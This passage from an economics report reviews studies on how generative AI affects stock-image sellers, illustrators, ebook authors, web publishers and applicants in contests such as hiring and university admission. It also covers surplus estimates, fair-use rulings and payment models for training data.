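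According to the newer analysis, AI images also cluster together, which limits the value of each additional one. The hundredth AI picture of a handshake adds very little, and it can even do harm if buyers have to scroll past it. The chance that any given image would sell did fall. Mankiw and Whinston's argument about excessive entry applies well to this market, because the fixed price stays above the tiny cost of licensing an image one more time. The waste from excessive entry is limited, though, because AI images cost so little to make.

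The extra sales may also overstate buyers' gains. Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images, so someone who downloads ten instead of five within that allowance may place little value on the last five. Some new customers may have come from rival image sites, whose losses the data don't include. Goldberg and Lam do not fully calculate the effect on welfare. Still, buyers saw the AI labels and chose those images anyway, so it is hard to argue that AI only replaced equivalent human work.

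Human artists' sales fell by 28% and their number by 29%, so average sales per remaining artist barely changed. Those who left had probably been selling less than average, in which case those who stayed lost sales too. In small, specialised markets, sales grew most in percentage terms and production moved almost entirely to AI. Human artists fared better in pictures of people, where sellers need a signed release from the person shown.

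### Illustrators on Pixiv

Pixiv is a Japanese website where artists post anime- and manga-style pictures, mostly free to view. Many artists use it to find customers for paid subscriptions and commissions. In October 2022 the company Anlatan launched NovelAI's image generator, which was unusually good at this style. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) compared illustrators with comic artists, whose work was harder for the tool because a character has to look the same in every panel. A month after the launch, AI accounted for 22% of new illustrations but only 4% of new comics.

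Fewer than 0.5% of established artists adopted AI, so Kim and colleagues focused on the rest. Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to comic artists', and by 14.3% among those who linked to a site where they sold their work. Each illustration also received fewer bookmarks. Both effects were stronger for artists who drew characters from franchises, such as a popular game, for which AI users had uploaded large numbers of pictures. This suggests that competition, and not just discouragement or anger about AI, caused at least part of the fall. The most exposed illustrators began drawing characters from more franchises and avoiding subjects that were common in AI pictures.

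Viewers can look at only so many pictures in an evening. When they bookmark an AI picture instead of a human one, the artist loses some attention and perhaps a future customer, while the viewer gains only the extra value they get from the AI picture over the human one. The study by Kim and colleagues is good evidence of harm to illustrators, but it did not measure the viewers' gain, so it can't show whether the harm was mostly a transfer of value.

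### Did AI produce books that people want to read?

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) examined this question using Amazon ebooks in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*. New releases rose from about 100,000 a month in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. In the travel category, monthly releases peaked at nine times their earlier level. They ran sample pages from about 48,000 books through AI-detection software, which flagged almost none of the books from before 2023 but more than half of those from 2025.

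Having many more new works can help readers even if most are bad. Publishers can't reliably predict which books will succeed, so more attempts should produce more successes. In music, digital recording and distribution led to many more songs, including some good ones that record labels might never have released. This argument works only if the new attempts have a reasonable chance of being good. AI songs can also reduce other musicians' income, because streaming services pay musicians from shared revenue.

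AI books received 61% fewer customer ratings on average than other books in the same category and month. Reimers and Waldfogel use ratings as a stand-in for sales. The 200 most popular new titles in a typical category and month were no better than they would have been with fewer releases. The improvement was among lower-ranked titles, where readers had a larger number of moderately successful books to choose from.

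To put a value on this, Reimers and Waldfogel used a nested logit model, a standard way to infer how much buyers value products from how many they buy:

consumer surplus is proportional to ln[1 + (Σ e^(δⱼ/(1−σ)))^(1−σ)].

Here δⱼ is the average appeal of book j, which Reimers and Waldfogel infer from its ratings, and the sum runs over all new releases in a year. σ, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the new books substitute for one another. If σ is near 1, readers see the books as almost interchangeable, and one more adds almost nothing. They took σ = 0.443 from their earlier research and calculated surplus with and without the AI books.

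As long as new releases are a small part of everything people could buy, the formula simplifies. If AI books account for a share a of the use of new books, then

surplus with AI books ÷ surplus without them ≈ (1 − a)^−(1−σ).

Working backwards from the published gains gives the implied share of use in the last column.

| Year of release | AI share of releases by year end | Gain in consumer surplus | Implied AI share of use |
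|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 30% | 0.44% | about 1% |
| 2024 | 45% | 3.26% | about 6% |
| 2025 | over 60% | 7.23% | about 12% |

More than half of the new books in 2025 contained AI, but they drew only about an eighth of reader demand. The gains for 2025 range from 3.2% if σ is 0.75 to 9.8% if σ is 0.25, measured as a share of the surplus from that year's new books, not from all books.

For every 100 sales of new books in 2025, about 12 were of AI books. The model implies that without AI, the other books would have sold about 93 copies instead of 88, so about 5 of the 12 AI sales replaced sales of other new books and 7 were additional. This split follows from the assumed value of σ, so it is not independent evidence. Some of the 7 may also have replaced sales of older books, because the model counts buying an older book as part of the alternative to buying a new one.

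Established authors were not driven out. Those who had published before 2023 released more books from 2024 onwards. *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), the later version of the research, reports that their output without AI stayed stable. Interest in human-written books also held steady. A collapse in their sales would be visible in such data, but a 5% loss could easily go undetected.

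Illustrators and stock photographers fared worse than authors, perhaps because their buyers care less about who made the work. A journalist who needs a picture of a petrol pump will accept any good one, whereas a reader who likes a novelist wants that novelist's next book. AI images made up about 60% of sales on the stock-image platform, compared with about 12% for AI books. AI books attract fewer readers than human books, mostly because less experienced and less popular authors are the most likely to use AI, but the gap is closing. The drop in readership when the same author uses AI shrank between 2023 and 2025, apparently because the models improved. Estimates that end in 2025 probably understate both readers' gains and the competition that authors face now.

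### Work beyond the platforms

Upwork earned about $689 million in revenue in 2023, mostly from its share of what clients pay freelancers. Even a severe slump there would be small compared with the $172 billion a year that American users say they gain from AI. The larger uncertainty is whether salaried writers and artists will be affected in the same way. For American artists as a whole, *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* finds weaker employment growth in 2023 in the more exposed occupations, but in only some comparisons. *Creative work in the age of generative AI* reports that artists use AI mainly for ideas, drafts and basic tasks, and less often to replace the finished work. These findings could mean that the effects appeared first on platforms because hiring there is so flexible, or that the platforms' short, standard jobs are a special case.

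Freelancers who lose work on one platform may find it elsewhere, but Hui and colleagues had no data on jobs outside Upwork. They cite earlier research finding that few freelancers use several platforms and that online and ordinary hiring are poor substitutes for each other. Chin and colleagues cite a study by Yiu and others in which freelancers exposed to AI moved into new fields and bid for more valuable contracts, though specialised skills made this harder. One freelancer Hasan interviewed had moved from graphic design to academic writing, which AI can also do. As with Lena's eight hours, what society gains from a freelancer's freed time depends on their next job, which the platform studies don't record.

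Beginners may lose more than their current income. Many freelancers learn the trade and build a reputation by designing simple logos and writing short articles. If those jobs disappear, fewer people will gain the skills for the harder work that clients still want from humans. That loss of skills would take years to appear, and it isn't counted in clients' savings or platforms' sales.

Some people care whether a human made a work. For them, an AI novel and a human novel with the same words are different goods. Amazon asks authors to disclose AI-generated text but does not tell readers. Someone who would pay $10 for a human author's memoir but only $2 for an AI-generated one may therefore buy the AI-generated one believing that a human wrote it. That purchase counts as a benefit in Reimers and Waldfogel's model, even though the reader would regret it on learning the truth.

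Labels let buyers act on such preferences. On the stock-image platform, where sellers must label AI images, many buyers did not mind them. That is weak evidence about buyers of novels, songs or portraits, where the artist's identity is often part of the appeal. Sales data also omit the loss to people who never buy the work but would be sorry to live in a culture where few humans make it. That loss is real, but nobody yet has a good estimate of its size.

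## Whether AI weakens the sources it draws on

When AI takes readers or customers from people who make things, that transfer of value could also destroy value later. Models learn from human work, and many AI tools also look up current web pages to answer questions. If AI answers divert the readers or income that support this work, people may produce less of it, and later answers may get worse.

Suppose a website spends $500 on a guide to a new tax form. The guide gets 30,000 visits, each worth 10 cents to the reader and 2 cents in advertising to the website, so readers gain $3,000 and the website makes a $100 profit. Then a search engine starts to summarise the guide, and 12,000 people read the summary instead, which saves each of them 2 cents' worth of time. Readers gain another $240, the website loses $240 in advertising, and total surplus stays at $3,100. But the website now makes a $140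 loss, so it doesn't write a guide next year. Unless someone else does, society loses $3,100.

There is strong evidence that AI answers divert readers from the sources they draw on. The evidence that people publish less as a result is much weaker, and there is little sign so far that AI answers have got worse.

### Clicks and visits after AI summaries

The best evidence on diverted readers is an experiment with AI Overviews, the summaries that Chegg blames for its losses. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) had 1,065 Americans install a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid the Overviews and moved the other results up. Overviews appeared on about 42% of searches. On those searches, people clicked on an average of 0.38 unpaid results when they saw the Overview and 0.61 when the extension hid it. In a newer analysis,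 Agarwal and Sen estimate that Overviews reduce unpaid clicks on those searches by 39.8%. If people would otherwise click equally often on all searches, Overviews reduce unpaid clicks overall by about 17% (42% × 39.8%).

People who saw Overviews did not rate their searches as better or easier than people who didn't. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026), an opinion piece, goes too far in concluding that Overviews give users nothing. Anyone who saw an Overview could still scroll down and click. Fewer people did, which suggests that the summary was often enough. Saving a few seconds per search is hard to notice in a survey but adds up over billions of searches. Some people may also have stopped at a wrong answer, which a satisfaction survey would miss too.

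Earlier browsing data support this. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) followed 900 American adults in March 2025. The participants clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in only 1% of visits to pages that had one.

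The effect on Wikipedia was smaller. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares about half a million English articles with their German and French versions, because Google introduced Overviews in the United States in May 2024 but not in the European Union until 2025. By the end of 2024, search visits to the English articles had fallen by about 5% relative to the others, or roughly 100 million visits a month. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if Overviews affected only American readers, their visits fell by 12–14%. But Google was extending the feature to other countries at the time, so the American decline was probably smaller.

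Publishers' own figures show larger losses. Google Search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell by 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, twice as steeply as the year before, according to data from the analytics company Chartbeat in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). These figures have no comparison group, so they include changes unrelated to AI. Chatbots replace few of the lost visits, since they supply less than 1% of publishers' page views, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026).

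Total readership has held up better than search traffic. *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that search's share of page views fell from 21% to 12% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but overall traffic held. More readers now come directly or through links in messages. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports that visits to top American news sites fell by 30% between November 2024 and August 2026, although the starting month included a presidential election.

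Individual sites can lose far more traffic than the average. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that the travel blog The Planet D closed after its traffic fell by 90% following the introduction of Overviews.

Google disputes that AI is reducing traffic to websites. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025), its head of search wrote that total clicks from unpaid results were "relatively stable year-over-year" and that people were searching more than ever. The Decoder notes that Google did not release detailed figures. Total clicks could be stable even if news publishers are losing visits, because clicks may have moved from publishers to forums or shops. But Agarwal and Sen found that Overviews did not lead people to search more or stay longer on the sites they visited.

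In December 2026 Google began showing website owners how many clicks they get from its AI features. Google says that half of the sites that appear in those features daily have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. In a small, unrepresentative check, Wilson-Beales (2026, *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*) did not find a higher rate for most of the sites. Wilson-Beales also points out that the new reports can't show how many visits AI has displaced.

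### Do people publish less?

*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) found no decline in news production. After ChatGPT's release, publishers advertised no fewer editorial jobs relative to other roles, and they did not publish more text. They added more images and interactive features, which are harder for chatbots to reproduce. But the main analysis stops in May 2024, when Google's AI Overviews arrived, so it can't show how publishers responded to the steepest losses.

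Evidence from after that date is mostly anecdotal. Business Insider cut 21% of its staff after its search traffic fell 55%, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. That fall is measured from April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so AI can't explain all of it.

Results from other kinds of work are mixed. Programmers post far fewer questions on Stack Overflow, and illustrators upload less to Pixiv, but established authors have kept writing books. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research by Lyu and others that found that Wikipedia articles resembling ChatGPT's output drew fewer views, but found only weak evidence that they were edited less. Activity on Reddit rose after AI Overviews appeared, perhaps because they often link to it.

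### Taitler and Ben-Porat's model

*Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2025) shows how a useful chatbot could leave all its users worse off. The title refers to a 1968 result that a new road can lengthen everyone's journey because each driver chooses the route that is fastest for them.

In the model, people ask questions over a series of rounds, using either a chatbot or a human forum. The chatbot is most valuable just after its provider trains it, and it loses value each round until the next training because its knowledge goes out of date. The forum becomes less valuable as people leave, since fewer are there to answer. In each round after the first, people choose by looking at what each option was worth in the round before:

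share using the chatbot = e^(βC) / (e^(βC) + e^(βF)).

C is the chatbot's value in the previous round, F is the forum's, and β measures how strongly people respond to the difference. If β is zero, people split evenly between the two regardless of value, and if it is very large, nearly everyone chooses the one with the higher value.

In Taitler and Ben-Porat's example, β is 1 and the forum is worth 1 to each user if everyone uses it. Its value falls in proportion to the share who leave. The chatbot starts with a value of 3, loses half its value each round and is never retrained. Everyone uses the chatbot in the first round. Their formulas give the values in the table.

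| Round | Share using chatbot | Chatbot's value | Forum's value | Average user's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 95% | 1.50 | 0.05 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 81% | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 64% | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 42% | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 35% | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.43 |

Without the chatbot, users would get 1 in every round. They are better off with it for the first two rounds and worse off afterwards. Over 20 rounds, they get about 12 instead of 20.

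This example is less alarming than it looks. Users lose partly because a third of them keep choosing a chatbot that has become almost worthless. The provider also wouldn't choose this plan, because it would lose customers. Its most profitable plan is to train in seven of the 20 rounds, which leaves users better off than with the forum alone.

But Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that the most profitable plan can also be harmful. Suppose β is so large that people always choose the better option, and that an empty forum is worth nothing. Once everyone uses the chatbot, it is worth more than the empty forum however outdated it gets, so nobody leaves and the provider has no reason to pay for more training. With the same starting values, users get a total of 6 instead of 20 over 20 rounds. They would all gain by returning to the forum together, but nobody gains by returning alone.

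This result holds only if the provider has no serious rivals. Users would switch to a company that trained its chatbot more often, and several companies now compete to release better models. The result also depends on the forum becoming useless when people leave, but Stack Overflow's old answers remain online. Chatbots that can search the web or read a new program's documentation also go out of date more slowly than in the model.

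The model also leaves out the risk that AI will run out of new human work to train on. In the model, each round of training restores the chatbot to its full value, even if nobody has posted anything new on the forum. So the paradox is about users getting stuck with a neglected product, and it can't show whether AI would get worse if people wrote less.

### Other sources of training data

AI companies have at least three ways to replace missing human writing. One is synthetic data, training material that models produce. It works best when a computer can check the result, for example by running a program or verifying a proof. AI's recent success in mathematics suggests that models can improve a great deal this way. When answers are hard to check, errors can spread from one model to the next.

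Companies can also learn from conversations with users. When a programmer pastes an error message into a chatbot, tries its suggestion and reports that it worked, the conversation contains much the same information as a Stack Overflow thread, but only one provider receives it.

Finally, companies hire doctors, lawyers, programmers and other experts to write and grade answers. This creates paid work to replace what volunteers once did for free, and companies can direct it at the specific things a model gets wrong.

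None of these methods can reveal what happened at last night's council meeting if no reporter attended. The loop in which AI weakens its own sources is therefore most dangerous for news, product tests and other first-hand information, and least dangerous for programming and mathematics, even though the usual example of it is Stack Overflow, a programming site.

### Opt-outs and licences

A publisher could try to protect itself by withholding its work from AI companies. About 75% of the top publishers that Zhao and Berman studied had instructed AI companies' crawlers (the programs that collect web pages) not to collect their pages. In the six weeks after large publishers did this, their visits fell by about 7% relative to others. Some of the lost visits came from crawlers, but visits by a smaller panel of human readers fell similarly, though that estimate is less certain. Publishers may have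 lost readers who would have seen their names in chatbots' answers.

Opting out of Google's Overviews has a similar weakness, because if one newspaper withdraws, Google can still write a summary from other sources, and the newspaper loses the visits anyway. Radsch reports that in September 2025 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, declined to order Google to offer publishers an opt-out from its AI products because no publisher had testified. Competition authorities in the European Union, Britain, Brazil and India are examining the issue.

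Licensing offers publishers money instead of visits. Google is testing licences and payments, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Agarwal and Sen warn that large publishers can negotiate such deals but small ones often can't, and that a payment doesn't replace the chance to turn a visitor into a subscriber. As with Stack Overflow's deals, the payments can support future work only if they depend on new material and reach the people who produce it.

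### Fair use and the $1.5 billion settlement

How much AI companies must pay depends partly on fair use, the American legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled on whether fair use covers training on books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that it covered the training but did not allow Anthropic to build a permanent library of pirated copies. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and the court gave final approval in July 2026.

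The settlement compensates for past piracy, so it gives authors little reason to write new books. Under Alsup's ruling, a company can buy a single copy of a book, scan it and train on it. An author's income from future training could then be as small as the royalty on one sale.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the AI company, but only because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm. Chhabria wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many cases because a model trained on books could flood the market with competing works and so weaken the incentive to write. Alsup had rejected this argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would create too many competitors.

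When an AI book takes a sale from a human author's book, the result is mostly a transfer, so a flood of AI books reduces total surplus mainly if the lost income stops authors from writing books that readers would have valued more. There is little sign of that so far. The flood is also hard to attribute to training on any one author's books, because leaving them out would barely change it, although leaving out all books might change it a great deal.

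Taxes could raise money for creators without settling the legal question. Faivre and Cen argue in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that governments could tax AI companies and direct some of the revenue to people whose work trained the models. They warn that such taxes are difficult to design, partly because it is hard to say which activities count as AI.

### How payment can increase displacement

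Paying creators for training data may keep them supplying it, but customers may still stop buying their work. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* models a platform, such as a stock-photo site, that sells both human-made pictures and pictures from an AI trained on them. There are two creators, and one makes better pictures than the other. Customers differ in taste, so a human-made picture may not be exactly what they want, while the AI can match any taste exactly. The platform sets one price for human-made pictures and another for AI pictures.

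If creators aren't paid for training data, they earn money only from their own sales, and they take their data with them if they leave the platform. The platform therefore keeps the price of human-made pictures low enough for the weaker creator to cover her costs from sales. If the platform has to share its AI revenue with creators, her share covers those costs instead. The platform can then raise the price of human-made pictures and steer customers to the AI without losing her data.

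The table applies the model's formulas to the values in its main illustration, scaled to 1,000 customers. A perfectly matched picture is worth $7 from the better creator, $4 from the weaker one and $5.50 from the AI. Creators receive 30% of the revenue from their own sales and, in the second column, also split 30% of AI revenue equally.

| | No payment for data | Payment for data |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a human-made picture | $3.51 | $6.25 |
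| Price of an AI picture | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| Weaker creator's sales | 49 | 0 |
| Better creator's sales | 349 | 75 |
| AI sales | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's surplus | $0 | $712 |
| Better creator's surplus | $277 | $814 |
| Platform's profit | $4,289 | $3,889 |
| Consumer surplus | $621 | $28 |
| Total surplus | $5,187 | $5,443 |

Both creators gain, although one no longer sells anything. Total surplus rises by $256 because many customers switch to pictures that suit them better. Consumers lose $593, since the AI's price leaves its buyers no surplus and human-made pictures cost more. The platform loses $400, so in this example it would pay creators only if the law required it.

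The result still holds if customers need some effort to get the right picture from the AI, but if they need a lot of effort, demand for human-made work returns. The result also depends on a single platform setting both prices. If a rival site sold human-made pictures for $3.51, the platform could not easily charge $6.25. News websites have less bargaining power than the creators in the model because an AI company can often replace one site's article with another's.

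Creators in the model choose whether to stay on the platform and, when the platform pays them, whether to supply data, but they don't choose how good their work is. The weaker creator receives the same share of AI revenue as the better one, even, in one extension, when her data contribute almost nothing to the AI. A real scheme with equal shares could therefore reward people for uploading large numbers of careless pictures. If the platform instead pays according to how much each creator's data improve the AI, the weaker creator may earn too little to stay.

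## Uses of AI that cancel each other out

If AI improves one applicant's chances of getting a job, it lowers the other applicants' chances, because only one of them can have the job. If all of them use AI, the gains can cancel out while the costs of using it remain. By contrast, when AI helps someone make a picture, a buyer can benefit without depriving anyone else of one.

### Contests for a fixed prize

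*An Introduction to Contests*, a textbook chapter, defines a contest as a situation in which several people compete for a prize by spending effort or money. Each contestant's expected payoff is

chance of winning × value of the prize − amount spent.

The chances add up to one, so one person's chance can rise only if someone else's falls.

Suppose ten equally good applicants want a job that is worth $1,000 more to each of them than their next-best option. AI help with the application costs $10, of which the provider spends $2 on computing.

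| Applicants using AI | Chance with AI | Chance without AI | Applicants' total gain | Provider's profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10% | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| One | 15% | 9.4% | $990 | $8 | $998 |
| Nine | 10.6% | 5% | $910 | $72 | $982 |
| All ten | 10% | – | $900 | $80 | $980 |

Suppose ten equally able applicants compete for a job worth $1,000 to each of them. The first to use AI pays $10 and raises their chance of getting the job from 10% to 15%. That increase is worth $50 and comes from the other nine applicants' chances. Once nine applicants use AI, the tenth has only a 5% chance without it and so buys it too. Everyone then has a 10% chance again and is $10 poorer. Of the $100 they spent, $80 is a transfer to the AI provider, and only the $20 spent on computing is lost to society. Society could still gain if AI saved the applicants time, or if they differed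 in ability and AI helped the employer find the best one.

Asking these applicants what AI is worth to them would give a misleading answer. Each would want $40 to give it up while the others kept it, so a survey like the Stanford one would record $400 of benefits even though AI left the ten of them $100 worse off.

Cheaper AI does not necessarily reduce the waste. In a standard model from the economist Gordon Tullock, a contestant's chance equals their share of everyone's total effort. If n people compete for a prize worth V and effort costs c per unit, each person increases their effort x until one more unit adds only as much expected prize as it costs:

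V(n − 1)/(n²x) = c, so each person spends cx = V(n − 1)/n².

In this model, the price of effort doesn't affect how much each competitor spends. Ten people competing for $1,000 spend $90 each whether a page of application costs $10 or 10 cents, because at the lower price each writes 900 pages instead of 9. Real employers stop reading long before page 900, so AI can also make a contest cheaper.

### Hirshleifer on private information

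Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed that knowledge can benefit its owner without benefiting society. In his example, each person will have 200 units of corn next year if conditions are good and 80 if they are bad. People can trade in advance claims that pay one unit of corn in one of the two cases. A good-year claim costs 0.3 units of today's corn, and a bad-year claim 0.5.

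Someone who secretly learns that the year will be good can sell 80 bad-year claims for 40 units of today's corn and use that corn to buy 133 more good-year claims. They end up with 333 units instead of 200, and the extra 133 come from other people. If everyone hears the news at once, bad-year claims become worthless and nobody can profit from trading. Everyone still gets the 200 units they would have had anyway, so the community should pay nothing for the forecast.

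Public information becomes valuable when people can use it to produce more. Hirshleifer adds a choice between an investment that yields 25 units if the year is good and one that yields 24 if it is bad. If everyone knows that the year will be good, they all choose the first. A person who keeps the news secret still chooses the second, because its yield sells for more at the old prices (24 × 0.5 = 12, against 25 × 0.3 = 7.5).

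By this reasoning, a trader who uses AI to predict a company's profits an hour before the company publishes them mostly takes money from slower traders, while an AI weather forecast that farmers see before planting can increase the harvest.

### Test preparation and university places

University admission is a contest when the number of places is fixed. *The Race for Elite Destinations* (Kim, 2026) studies South Korea, where educating a child takes about 9% of a family's after-tax income over 25 years. Nearly three quarters of that pays for private education, mostly tutoring. Yet spending more on private education predicted no measurable improvement in entrance-exam scores, entry into sought-after careers or wages at age 29.

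Kim argues that when all families spend more, the score needed for admission rises and the same children get in. This doesn't fully explain the findings, because a family that outspends the others should still see its own child do better. The estimates may miss this effect, for example if parents spend more when a child is struggling. If tutoring really doesn't raise scores, families are wasting their money regardless of what others spend. Either way, the tutoring industry's revenue greatly overstates the value it creates.

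Society may therefore gain even as test-preparation firms lose money. Walport (2026) announced in *Prep for the SAT with practice tests in Gemini* that Google's chatbot Gemini offers free full-length practice tests for the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Suppose 1,000 students compete for 100 places and each pays $500 for a course. If they all switch to free AI preparation of the same quality, the same 100 get in and the students save $500,000 in total. Part of the saving is a transfer from the course's owners, and the rest is new value if the teachers find other useful work.

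Free preparation can also widen access to poorer students. In Kim's data, 57% of families in the poorest fifth paid for private education, compared with 85% in the richest fifth. Wider access doesn't create more places, so poorer students take places that richer ones would have had. Total surplus rises only if the new students make better use of the places, though many people would value the fairer competition for its own sake.

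Families may also spend the savings on another part of the contest. *Priced In or Bet On?* (2026) cites a study by Jia and others of a Chinese city where property prices in good school districts rose after the government restricted tutoring in 2021. Spending more on housing is less wasteful than spending on tutoring, because a higher price for an existing house is mostly a transfer from buyers to owners. The time students spend studying is a more serious problem. Korean children aged 10 to 18 already study for about 18 hours a week outside school, and an unlimited supply of free practice tests could increase that.

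### AI-written job applications

The most detailed evidence on AI in a real contest comes from Freelancer.com, a platform similar to Upwork. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, analysed 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024 for about 61,000 coding jobs, most paying between $30 and $250. They used a language model to score how well each application was tailored to the job, on a scale from 0 to 18. They also measured how long workers took to apply after opening the advertisement.

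Before ChatGPT, a tailored application was a signal, meaning an action that takes effort and reveals something an employer can't see directly. Workers who spent longer on an application usually wrote a more tailored one, and if hired they were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers were willing to pay more for these workers.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
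| Average score for tailoring | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Extra amount employers would pay for a clearly better-tailored application | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average time per application | 1.47 minutes | 1.08 minutes |
| Applicants' combined time per job | about 43 minutes | about 68 minutes |

An application counts as "clearly better-tailored" here if it scored one standard deviation above another. Applications written with the site's own AI tool scored 11.9 on average, and those that took longer scored lower. A high score also stopped predicting whether the worker would do the job well.

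The last row is the product of the two rows above it. Each application took less time, but the total time applicants spent applying for each job rose by about 60%, much as one would expect from Tullock's model. The comparison is rough because the number of applicants may have risen for other reasons, and the later times cover only the last few months of the data.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which writing takes no effort and employers learn nothing from it. In this market, employers hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fall by 5% and workers' surplus by 4%. Employers' surplus rises by less than 1%, because lower wages offset the lower ability of the workers they hire. Total surplus falls by only 1%, so most of the effect is a transfer from more able workers to less able ones.

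These results come from a simulation, not from observed changes in who got hired. The simulation takes the number of applicants as given, so it leaves out the burden of handling many more applications. It also leaves out any new ways employers might find to judge applicants, which would reduce the harm. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that cover letters on the same site had become less informative, but found no evidence of a change in overall matching rates or wages.

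Employers can rely more on work history instead. In the model in *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026), the best hiring rule gives more weight to qualifications and work history as applicants differ more in how well they can manipulate the rest of an application. This disadvantages newcomers, who have no history to show. Work history may also be a poor guide to ability. Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible characteristics such as reputation on the site explained only about 3% of the variation in workers' ability.

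Results from other settings also suggest that hiring has become less accurate. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports experiments by Cowgill and others in which applicants' access to ChatGPT made screening for jobs and start-up investments 4–9% less accurate. In a survey by the hiring-software company Greenhouse, 89% of British and Irish employers believed they had rejected real candidates whose applications seemed fake or AI-generated (Kitson, 2026, *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications*). The survey is weaker evidence because Greenhouse sells products for this problem and employers can't easily know whom they wrongly rejected.

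Employers' use of AI to evaluate job applications may start another contest among applicants. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that this preference does not depend on the candidate's quality. An applicant could then gain an advantage by paying for the favoured model, until rivals did the same.

Even if employers can still identify the best applicants, AI can make it more expensive to stand out. Suppose an applicant gains $100 if the employer judges them to be strong, and each unit of polish in an application costs a weak applicant $20 of effort and a strong one $10. The strong applicant needs five units, which cost $50, because matching them would cost a weak applicant the full $100. If AI reduces the cost per unit to $5 for the weak applicant and $4 for the strong one, the strong applicant needs 20 units, which cost $80, to give the employer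 the same information as before.

*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models this mechanism and finds that a provider can profit by improving its tool for weaker applicants, because stronger ones then have to buy more. Employers can limit the problem with evidence that AI can't easily imitate, such as a supervised work trial. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) models work that is valuable only as a signal, such as a student's essay. As long as the market can still tell people's abilities apart, no student gains from being able to buy AI output, and any rise in total surplus goes to the AI industry. If the work is useful in itself and AI is cheap enough, everyone can gain.

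Some writing help seems to improve the match between workers and employers, or at least not worsen it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* also cites a field experiment by Wiles and others in which a tool that corrected jobseekers' writing, without generating text for them, led to more hires and higher wages. Employers seemed no less satisfied. Correcting errors may make a good applicant's abilities easier to see, whereas generated text can hide that an applicant lacks those abilities.

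### Music streaming and the royalty pool

Musicians on streaming services also compete for shared royalties. Usually, a service puts part of its revenue into a royalty pool and divides it according to how often people play each track. Suppose a pool of $7,000 covers one million streams, all of human-made music. If AI tracks add 20,000 streams and the pool stays the same size, the human artists' share falls to 1,000,000/1,020,000 of the pool, and they lose about $137. If the AI streams had replaced human ones instead, the artists would have lost $140.

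The artists lose almost as much in either case because subscribers pay the same however much they listen. Extra listening can therefore be new value for listeners and still take money from other artists. The pool of subscription money grows only if AI music attracts new subscribers or lets the service charge more. New human songs also take a share of the pool, but AI can produce far more songs than people can.

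The French streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). But Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) reports that AI tracks make up only 1–3% of streams, and that 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. People typically commit this fraud by using bots to play their own tracks and collect royalties.

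If the fraud rate hasn't changed, genuine listening to AI music makes up 0.15% to 0.45% of streams. Deezer doesn't pay for streams it identifies as fraudulent, so AI tracks take less than half a percent of the royalty pool from other artists, not counting any fraud Deezer misses. Successful fraud only transfers money, since nobody hears the music, and both the bots and the detection software use resources.

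The effects may be larger on other services. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, which probably explains part of their low share of streams. Cetemen and Ozdenoren cite a blind test in which 97% of listeners couldn't tell AI music from human music. A service that recommended both equally might therefore move much more money to people who upload AI tracks, while listeners enjoyed the music about as much as before.

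### Acemoglu's harmful tasks

Acemoglu warns that some AI tasks can raise GDP but make people worse off. Besides manipulative content, MIT Sloan's summary of his paper mentions addictive algorithms and more sophisticated security threats. If criminals use AI to attack companies and the companies buy AI to defend themselves, GDP may rise even though the companies are no safer than before.

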